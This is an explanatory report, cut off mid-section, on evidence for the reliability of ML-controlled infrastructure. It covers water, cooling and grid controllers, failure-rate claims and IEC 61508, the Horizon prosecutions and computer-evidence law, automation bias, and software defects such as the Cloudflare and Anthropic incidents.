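# Evidence for the reliability of infrastructure controlled by machine learning

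## Machine-learning control and the reliability claim

A control system reads sensors and sends commands to equipment such as pumps, valves, chillers and circuit breakers. Engineers have traditionally written the rules that turn readings into commands. In a learned controller, the component that picks the commands is instead trained on recorded data or by trial and error. Owners of water works, power grids, data centres and taxi fleets now use such components, and many describe the results as reliable. In engineering, a reliability claim states more specifically that a named version of a system fails no more often than a given rate, with a given confidence, under given conditions. A slogan or a percentage alone omits most of this information.

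In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard it. They note that a failing model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, while a failing control system at a utility can cut off power or water. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene during a failure. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew a similar comparison in an earlier workshop report and noted that operators have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years. The precedent is decent evidence that utilities tend to adopt technology before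 securing it. But it doesn't provide a failure rate for any learned controller, so it doesn't rule out a sound reliability claim from a utility that has tested its controller well.

### What learned controllers run today

*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by South Korea's state water company, K-water, gives an unusually detailed public account of the software that controls all eight treatment processes at the company's Hwaseong plant. The software's models run every one to five minutes. To dose coagulant, the chemical that clumps dirt together, the software takes live readings of temperature, acidity, turbidity and conductivity. It sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts a dose with a regression model and sets the dosing equipment. According to notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the plant has a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day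 and a staff of 25, and human involvement in the dosing rates is minimal.

RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Much of the newer work is meant to help control-room staff. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports federal funding for tools that support operators in real time. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a national laboratory testing such tools with Amazon Web Services, for decisions such as where to shut off power during a wildfire.

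Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data centres, announced a cooling controller that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and sends temperature targets straight to the units that distribute coolant. Conventional controllers wait for the coolant to warm up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller reads the power draw of the computer racks instead and, according to the company, responds in under ten seconds. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, is extending the controller across its liquid-cooled fleet.

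Amazon Web Services offers its cloud customers predictive scaling, which forecasts a service's load from past traffic and starts servers before the load arrives. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* sets the more ambitious goal of software that reroutes traffic when it predicts saturation and repairs common faults without human involvement. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical architecture for such a car, in which the perception system alone has eight separate computer-vision components and the planning and control systems may also contain learned parts.

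Most of the numbers that owners publish about these systems measure savings, which a controller could achieve while still failing dangerously once a year. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports savings of more than 4% of chemical costs and more than 5% of electricity costs. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, lists 14% less chemical use, 10% less power and a "carbon reduction rate" of 117% for the same plant, with no baseline for any of them. In cooling, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a production data centre, as well as the 40% saving that Google engineers reported in 2016, which critics later faulted for lack of peer review and reproducibility. Phaidra's other headline figure, 75–80% less temperature overshoot than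 well-tuned conventional controllers during sudden load increases, is closer to measuring failure, but it is the vendor's own result. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage.

### Three degrees of authority

A learned component can advise an operator, who decides whether to act. It can also control equipment automatically within fixed limits, or work as an agent that receives a goal, chooses the steps and carries them out.

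Product names don't reliably show how much authority software has. Phaidra uses the word "agent" for its cooling controller, which adjusts temperature targets. It also supplies agents to the data-centre operator Aligned, but Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that these form a read-only layer that spots irregularities and offers guidance. In practice, the software's authority depends on which commands it can send and on who or what can stop them.

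*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two live experiments in commercial buildings that are a clear example of automatic control within limits. A chiller plant normally follows fixed rules, called the Sequence of Operations, which switch machines on and off and set temperature targets for ordinary controllers. In the experiments, the learned component chose only the targets. The ordinary controllers still tracked them, and control returned to the fixed rules whenever no available action was safe.

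Agents that choose their own actions are the newest of the three in infrastructure. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, the software supplier Xylem Vue describes agents as autonomous coordinators for water utilities, with humans validating some critical decisions. The reliability of such a design is harder to state because no one can fully list what the software might do or how it might cause harm. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for bounded autonomy on the related grounds that AI copes with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with cascading failures outside its training assumptions. They divide oversight into four modes and match them to sectors by task complexity, risk level and severity of consequences. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck?* similarly argues that operators should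 keep final authority in energy plants.

Owners sometimes move systems from one degree of automation to another. In 2024, SK ecoplant, a Korean environmental company, announced that AI which had only suggested settings to its operators would now execute them without intervention (Asia Business Daily, *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*). A good record as an adviser isn't enough to show that software will be reliable under automatic control, because operators ignore bad advice. Unless somebody logs each rejected suggestion and the reason for it, the record will show that the plant ran well but not what the software would have done alone.

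### The parts of a learned controller

A hypothetical water utility uses one learned controller to set the pumps at all 20 of its pumping stations. Together, the stations accumulate 20 × 24 = 480 station-hours of operation a day, or 175,200 a year. These figures are invented, but Bengaluru's water board has announced a similar real system, which uses AI to monitor and optimise pumps at 78 stations, according to a Kannada-language news report by ETV Bharat (2026).

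The controller has four parts. The model is a file of fitted numbers that turns readings into pump settings. The data supply provides those readings, which include reservoir levels, pressures, flows and perhaps the electricity tariff. Ordinary code collects the readings, converts units, runs the model on schedule and passes the result to the plant's control network (SCADA, the system through which operators watch and command remote equipment). The safety limits are a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks or overrides unsafe commands, such as an order to stop every pump that feeds a half-empty reservoir.

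Real systems divide in much the same way. K-water describes a chain from field sensors to SCADA to the model to pump switching. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned control of liquid cooling, proposes a deployment in which a compact model file sits inside the facility's control system, with live data coming in and validated commands going out over standard industrial protocols. "Guardrails" would stop the model from breaching temperature or power constraints. A flaw in any of the four parts can cause a failure, so testing the model file alone covers only one of them.

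Nor can anyone check the model line by line against a written specification. If a programmer writes "start pump 2 when the reservoir falls below three metres", a tester can compare the program with that sentence. For a learned component, the National Academies' committee explains, the training examples take the place of the written specification. Those examples can't cover every combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known cases should get a response between the two known responses. Some learning methods satisfy this assumption poorly. Outside the range of the examples, there is little basis for predicting the response. According to Shin, K-water's models are based on one to three years of operating data, and a storm of a severity seen once in 20 years has only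 about a one-in-seven chance of occurring in any three-year period.

A utility can and should still write down what it wants from the whole system, for example that mains pressure must never fall below a set value. The difficulty is showing that the model complies for every input. Mathematical proof methods exist, but the committee finds that they don't scale to large neural networks, which leaves testing. Its hardest examples come from computer vision, where nobody knows how to specify "there is a car in this image". A pump controller with a dozen numerical inputs and a small model is an easier case, and it may well be possible to prove some of its properties.

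As a remedy, the committee proposes specifying the data. Designers would divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, state how much training data each one needs and how that data must vary, and set stricter error targets where an error would do more harm. A separate team would write its own data requirements for testing. Each learned component would also report how uncertain its output is and raise an alarm at unfamiliar inputs. The committee concedes that some of the assumptions behind this approach can't be checked before deployment, especially the assumption that the data varied in every way that will matter later. It concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical basis gives too little weight to rare events. This conclusion applies to components, and a system built around one may still meet a strict target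 if other parts catch its errors, but someone has to show that they do.

### Defects, failures and rates

A defect is a flaw in code, data, objective or model that can cause a failure. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its owner required. A defect can exist long before it causes a failure. For example, a pressure sensor with the wrong units in its settings file may do no harm for a year, until the controller first has to rely on it.

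Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and exposure is whatever the owner counts failures over: hours, miles or demands. If the rate stays constant, the two are linked by

R(t) = e^(−λt).

At one failure per 10,000 station-hours, the hypothetical utility has a 95% chance of a day (480 station-hours) without failures. Over a year, the expected number of failures is 17.5, and there is almost no chance of having none. A reliability figure therefore means very little unless the period is stated.

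Availability is the share of time for which the system can do its job. In the long run it equals the average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time, so a system that fails often can still have high availability if repairs are quick. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and a system can be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. A driverless taxi that keeps stopping at the kerb is unreliable but may be quite safe. A controller that consistently carries out a badly chosen requirement is dangerous despite being reliable. Water utilities can't avoid harm by stopping the system, as the taxi can, because stopping the pumps is itself the hazard.

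Protective devices need a separate reliability measure because they sit idle most of the time. This measure, the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that a device fails when it is needed, such as when a low-pressure switch should start a standby pump.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is allowed to act, and the operational profile is how often each of those conditions occurs in real use. A change in the profile can change the failure rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a controller never fails in ordinary weather and fails once per 100 hours in a heatwave. The overall rate is one failure per 10,000 hours if heatwaves make up 1% of the year, and one per 2,000 hours if they make up 5%.

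### The safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or programmable equipment. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, with one scale for functions called on no more than once a year and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. ISO and IEC published a separate technical report on AI in 2024.

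| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A level applies to a particular safety function, such as "keep the pressure above the minimum", not to a company, product or model. It also sets requirements for how engineers design, review and test the function, so a low measured failure rate is not enough to achieve a level.

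### From "99.99% reliable" to a checkable claim

Suppose a utility announces that its controller is 99.99% reliable. That could mean at least four things, and the failures it would allow in a year depend greatly on which one the utility means.

| What the 99.99% refers to | What it allows in a year |
|---|---|
| Time for which the controller is running | 53 minutes of downtime |
| Commands that are safe, at one per station every five minutes | About 210 unsafe commands |
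| Station-hours without an unsafe command | About 18 station-hours with one |
| Chance that the whole utility has no failure all year | One failure in about 10,000 years |

A rate of 210 unsafe commands a year is about two million times higher than one failure in 10,000 years. Nobody can confirm or refute the announcement, because it isn't clear which of these the utility is promising. To make the claim checkable, the utility has to name the event it counts, its severity, the bound, the confidence, the conditions, the software version and the period. Here are two invented claims in that form.

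| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unsafe command: one that would push pressure or reservoir level outside the engineers' limits, even if a safety limit blocks it | Dangerous pressure loss: mains pressure low enough to let dirty groundwater into the pipes, with the controller's commands among the causes |
| Severity | Potential harm | Danger to public health |
| Bound | At most 1 per 10,000 station-hours | At most 1 per 10 million station-hours |
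| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Conditions | All 20 stations, all seasons, with the sensor faults and burst mains of ordinary service | The same, with the safety limits switched on |
| Version | One named release: model file, code and settings | The same, plus the release of the safety limits |
| Period | Twelve months from release | Twelve months from release |

The confidence figure describes the strength of the evidence. If the controller's true rate were worse than the bound, it would produce evidence good enough to pass at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. That probability would also depend on what one believed before seeing the evidence.

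A controller that only just meets Claim A issues an unsafe command somewhere in the utility about every three weeks, while one that only just meets Claim B causes a dangerous pressure loss about once in 57 years. On the IEC 61508 scale for continuous operation, Claim B's bound of 10⁻⁷ per station-hour is the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and Claim A's bound of 10⁻⁴ is ten times too high even for level 1. Claim B's bound is 1,000 times lower than Claim A's, so supporting it takes 1,000 times as much failure-free operation. If the controller only just meets Claim A, Claim B holds only if the safety limits, the water stored in the reservoirs and the operators prevent at least 999 of every 1,000 unsafe commands from causing a dangerous pressure loss.

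### Three yardsticks

Claims A and B each set an absolute rate. Such a rate has the advantage of being based on the harm the public can tolerate, regardless of how well the pumps were run before. Its weakness is that evidence about rare and serious events takes very long to gather.

Comparing a learned controller with the system it replaced is often easier than testing it against a fixed standard. Phaidra ran its controller and conventional ones in the same live data centres, so the results show which overshot more without anyone having to decide how much overshoot is tolerable. But a learned controller could halve the unsafe commands of the old pump timers and still not meet Claim A. Some designs also hand control back to fixed rules when no action looks safe. Attributing those hours, which are the hardest, to the old system makes the new one look better than it is. A fair comparison is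 between the whole new arrangement, including handovers, and the old one under the same conditions. Even that can miss effects on neighbouring operators. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that as more of its operators gained AI, the grid's overall performance began to slip, partly because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those with it. This is a simulation result from a working paper, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish how often it would occur.

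Comparison with a human operator is the most persuasive of the three in public and probably the hardest to do properly. Shin compares K-water's automatic dosing with operators who need more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality, and promises "Zero Human Error". The response time is a real benchmark, but the slogan is not, because a plant with no human in the dosing loop has no human dosing errors even when its model gets the dose wrong. A usable comparison needs to count the same event, defined the same way, for both the operators and the controller. Few utilities are likely to have such a count for their operators, and one that wants it has to start logging before the controller takes over.

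## Why no system should be presumed infallible

Suppose residents near one of the hypothetical utility's pumping stations say that their taps ran dry one night, and the utility replies that its controller's log shows normal pressure. If the residents have to show that the log is wrong, rather than the utility having to show that it is right, they will probably lose even when it is wrong, because they have no access to the model file, the code or the sensor records. Since 2000, English criminal law has placed the initial burden on the person who disputes the computer's evidence.

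### The presumption that a computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a document produced by a computer to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission for England and Wales recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have applied a rebuttable presumption that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, whoever relies on its output has to prove that it worked.

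In *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings: Hearsay and Related Topics*, the Law Commission relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by wrong data entry. That is roughly true of a broken traffic light, and courts already presumed that mechanical instruments worked. But it poorly describes large software systems, in which a defect may appear only after a rare sequence of events and then produce a plausible number. The Commission saw the danger to defendants and expected courts to apply the presumption so that nobody would be convicted merely because they had no means of obtaining evidence of a malfunction. This safeguard works only if the court can tell that such evidence might exist.

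### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Programmers wrote its rules, and it used no machine learning. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* notes that the Post Office had supported the 1999 change in the law.

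Computer Weekly reports that defendants had to explain to juries what was wrong with Horizon, when they could only point to the shortfalls. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010. Shortly before her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a defect that made branch accounts disagree with central records. The meeting notes, which her lawyers did not receive, included a warning that the defect could affect legal cases.

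In 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that the version of the software in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, that several defects had created false discrepancies in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. One defect came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where the system recorded a single £8,000 cash delivery four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating each recorded shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's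 *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The presumption was only partly to blame for the subpostmasters' convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal site, observes that nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any subpostmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* announced a review of the rule, but the ministry attributed the convictions to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, which no change to the presumption could fully prevent. Section 69 might not have stopped the convictions either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working, so a Post Office manager might have satisfied the section just as easily. The subpostmasters lacked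 access to Fujitsu's fault records, and the presumption made that worse by letting the Post Office start from the assumption that those records contained no relevant faults.

### Where reform stands

The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. The ministry mainly worries that so many prosecutions use computer evidence that proving every device sound would slow the courts. A revived section 69 could now cover text messages and social media posts. The ministry therefore proposed that any change should apply only to output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not to breathalyser readings or material that a device merely records.

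In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the official record of Parliament, she withdrew that amendment and returned in March with a milder one. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in three situations: where nobody challenged it, where nobody reasonably could, or where the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the worry about delay, because most computer evidence would be admitted without argument. She withdrew this version too, after the minister offered to keep working on the problem. Hansard also records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He complained that this would leave in place the "absurdity"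 of treating computer evidence as reliable. In Hansard, Baroness Kidron also asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system behind it, and requested a more considered review. The bill has since become the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). As of late 2026, the presumption appears to survive, and the clearest prospect for reform is a change to court procedure.

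Other countries require more from the party offering the evidence. Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone relies on their output. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence if the same evidence would face that test when given by a human expert. According to the National Law Review's summary of the draft, the party offering an AI output would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods reliably applied to the facts.

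The American wording suits learned components better than section 69 did. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the old section and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilistic. Asking whether the computer was "operating properly" would miss some failures of a learned controller. The controller can run as its developers intended, with no crash or corrupted file, and still choose a bad pump setting because nothing in its training resembled the conditions it faced.

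These rules concern evidence in court, so they don't determine whether a utility may run a learned controller. But the three-part test in Chakrabarti's second amendment would suit the hypothetical utility well. The utility should not have to prove its log correct for every hour of the year, but once residents give a reasonable ground for doubt, such as several dry taps on the same street, it should have to produce the sensor records, the software version and the list of known faults.

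Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, would go further and reverse the presumption. He expects insurers to provide cover where manufacturers can't yet offer the reliability that courts and customers want. That might work for a product with many buyers and a long claims history, but it would be harder for a single utility's controller, because an insurer would need much the same evidence as the court.

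### Automation bias

Changing the law would not change people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. This bias leads them to miss problems that the machine has not flagged (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission).

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a founding experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Half had only the gauges, and half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the aided group that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended something that the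 gauges contradicted, its users made the wrong response about 65% of the time. The participants were novices with nothing at stake, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a trained control-room operator would perform. But the comparison with unaided students shows that the aid itself made people worse at noticing what it missed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The first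 group averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). Because half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than this average difference.

This trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It does show that wrong recommendations still affected people with professional knowledge and training in AI. Pump operators do different work and may do better, particularly if they can see the reservoir level themselves. Even so, a utility that relies on operators to notice wrong suggestions should measure how often they do, by inserting such suggestions in a simulator. An operator's approval is also weak evidence that a suggestion was right, since the suggestion may have shaped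 the operator's judgement.

### "Removing people removes human error"

One response to people being this easily led is to remove them from the system altogether. K-water's promise of "Zero Human Error" is one version of this idea. The best-known version concerns driverless cars, and its supporters usually cite the statistic that human error causes 94% of crashes.

The number comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, a short note that Singh wrote in 2015 for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators examined 5,470 crashes in which someone had called an ambulance and at least one light vehicle needed towing. They assigned each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. They assigned it to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, and to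 vehicles and to the environment in about 2% each. Singh describes the critical reason as often the last failure in a chain of causes, and warns against interpreting it as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. The regulator, politicians and car companies later repeated the figure without the warning. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, publicly criticised the Department of Transportation for this.

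The 94% figure therefore describes who was in a position to act last. A driver who brakes too late on a badly lit, badly designed junction counts towards it, although better lighting might have prevented the crash. A driverless car still has to detect the pedestrian, predict where she will walk and choose when to brake, and its software can get each of these wrong. If investigators applied the same method to a fleet of driverless cars, they would probably assign most critical reasons to the driving software, simply because it would be the last thing able to act.

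A later analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), used the same survey to estimate how many crashes automation might prevent. Mueller and colleagues concluded that cars which only perceived better than people and never became incapacitated would avoid about a third of the crashes. To prevent most of the others, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. The estimate is based on old crash files rather than measurements of driverless cars, but it shows how much the achievable benefit depends on people's design choices.

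The 94% figure also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented. Incident records for pumping stations have the same gap. An operator who hears a strange noise from a pump and shuts it down early creates no incident, so a utility that counts only operators' mistakes will overestimate what it gains by replacing them. Even after automation, people still choose the training data, set the pressure limits and install the updates.

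### "It has never failed"

Owners also cite their systems' clean records. A clean record is evidence of reliability, and a longer one supports a lower failure rate. But no record can show that the rate is zero, and a short one is weak evidence. At a rate of three unsafe commands per 10,000 station-hours, three times the limit in Claim A, the hypothetical utility would still have about a one-in-three chance of a week with no unsafe commands.

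Horizon also shows that a record of no failures is only as reliable as the method used to recognise them. The Post Office recorded many of Horizon's errors as losses caused by subpostmasters, and each conviction then seemed to confirm that the software was sound. A water utility could make the same mistake if it logged every low-pressure event as a burst main or a faulty sensor without checking what the controller had commanded. Anyone assessing a clean record needs to know who classified the incidents and whether that person could tell if the controller had contributed to them.

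Even an accurate record covers only the conditions that occurred and the version that was running. For example, a controller that fails only in heatwaves would show no failures after a cool summer.

### Comparison with the alternative

Defenders of automation rightly reply that people and pump timers also fail. Nobody required proof that the older systems were reliable before putting them into use. The fair test is which system fails less. A regulator who insists on perfection will keep a safer system out of use, and the public will suffer harm that the safer system would have prevented.

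*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) compared introducing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures it modelled, introducing them earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

The same reasoning applies to the utility. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its old timers issue three unsafe commands per 10,000 station-hours and the learned controller issues one. Over a year the timers would issue about 53 and the controller about 18, so each year spent waiting for a perfect controller would mean about 35 more unsafe commands. But if the controller's true rate is six per 10,000 station-hours, introducing it would add about 53 a year. The argument for moving early therefore depends on knowing the controller's failure rate, which is in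 dispute. An owner has to demonstrate the improvement, which Kalra and Groves could set at 10% as an input to their model.

The comparison also has to include how severe failures are, not just how many occur. One defective model can make the same mistake at all 20 stations at once, while 20 separate timers are less likely to fail together. A controller that issues fewer unsafe commands might therefore still cause more dangerous pressure losses.

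No pump, operator or program could be proven never to fail, so it is unreasonable to demand that proof of a machine learning controller. A regulator has good reason to accept an imperfect controller on a limited scale when the existing one is demonstrably worse. The owner holds the logs and chose to install the controller, so the owner still has to state its failure rate, support that figure with evidence, and measure the old system in the same way. If the owner never logged the failures of its operators or timers, the comparison remains unproven, and pointing out that people make mistakes doesn't replace the missing evidence.

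## Defects in the written software around a model

Even when a learned controller's model is sound, the ordinary code around it can give it the wrong readings, run it incorrectly or corrupt its output. These defects are separate from those carried by training data, and the difference matters for testing. Traditional checks such as code analysis and requirements tracing are still right for the written code, although according to the National Academies committee they may not be enough for learned components.

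### From the sensor to the pump

At the hypothetical utility, a sensor measures the water level in a reservoir and a radio link carries the reading to the control room. If the link drops when the reservoir is full, badly written receiving code may keep sending the controller the last reading while the reservoir drains.

Data-preparation code converts the units and puts the readings in the order used in training. If the model was trained on pressures in metres of water and the code passes it 300 kilopascals unconverted, the model receives 300 instead of about 31. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in the programs that run large language models and found a similar mistake, in which a performance-measuring tool treated microseconds as seconds.

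Before running the model, engineers usually convert its file from the training format to a more compact one. Liu and colleagues traced 132 bugs to this stage. Most stopped the conversion, which alerts the engineers, but 22 produced a faulty file. Eight of those files looked complete and came with no warning. In one case the converter accepted a damaged input file and wrote an output file.

A numerical library does the model's arithmetic. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crashes from silent bugs, which can return a wrong number without an error message. To catch a wrong number, a tester has to know the right one, which is hard with a learned model because it has no written specification.

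A compiler may also translate the model into faster instructions for a particular chip. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs without a crash or warning. Over a year, such bugs made up 19.2% of the high-priority issues in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, and were almost as common as crashes. One common trigger was an extreme input value, which a pump controller could receive when a water main bursts.

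A chip may not support the number format a model uses. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) describes a compiler that silently accepted unsupported formats and reinterpreted the bits as larger integers, which corrupted the results.

Finally, the code sends the command to the pump. If the model numbers the pumps from zero and the control network numbers them from one, the wrong pump starts. A delayed command can also arrive after a newer one and overwrite it.

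Most of the evidence on libraries, compilers and chips comes from models far larger than a pump controller needs. A small model with a dozen inputs can often run on an ordinary processor without a specialised compiler, and a utility that runs it this way avoids many of these defects. The code that reads the sensors, prepares the data and sends commands can still have defects.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

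Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that each request came from an automated program (a bot) rather than a person. The model relies on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses to calculate the score. In its own report, Cloudflare (2025) explains how a defect in producing this file disrupted much of its network.

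The file came from a database query that ran every five minutes. The query asked for the columns of a table but didn't specify which database to look in. This made no difference until engineers changed the access permissions. The query then also returned the columns of a second, underlying database, and the duplicates doubled the size of the file.

The proxy, the program that routes traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. The enlarged file exceeded the limit, although doubling 60 gives only 120, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The newer version of the proxy checked the limit but had no code to handle a file that exceeded it, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

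| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customer traffic (the report's opening gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and staff begin investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Staff move two affected services to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff concentrate on restoring an earlier feature file |
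| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Diagnosis took about two hours, partly because the network kept recovering. The permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce either a good file or a bad one, and each new file spread quickly to every machine. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down at the same time.

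The older version of the proxy didn't crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. A water utility should worry more about this kind of failure than about a crash. When a controller crashes, an operator or a backup timer can take over, but a zero looks like a valid reading and the pumps will act on it.

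Nothing in the report suggests that the model's fitted numbers were wrong. At the time of the report, Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches to turn features off worldwide, and review how each proxy module handles errors. A reliability claim shouldn't count such fixes until somebody has tested them. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

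### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a period of worse answers from its Claude language models entirely to the infrastructure that runs them. Anthropic took weeks to establish that something was wrong, whereas Cloudflare's staff recognized their own problem within minutes.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users whose requests went to a wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so some people consistently got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

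The second fault, introduced on 25 August, was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, such as Thai words in an English answer.

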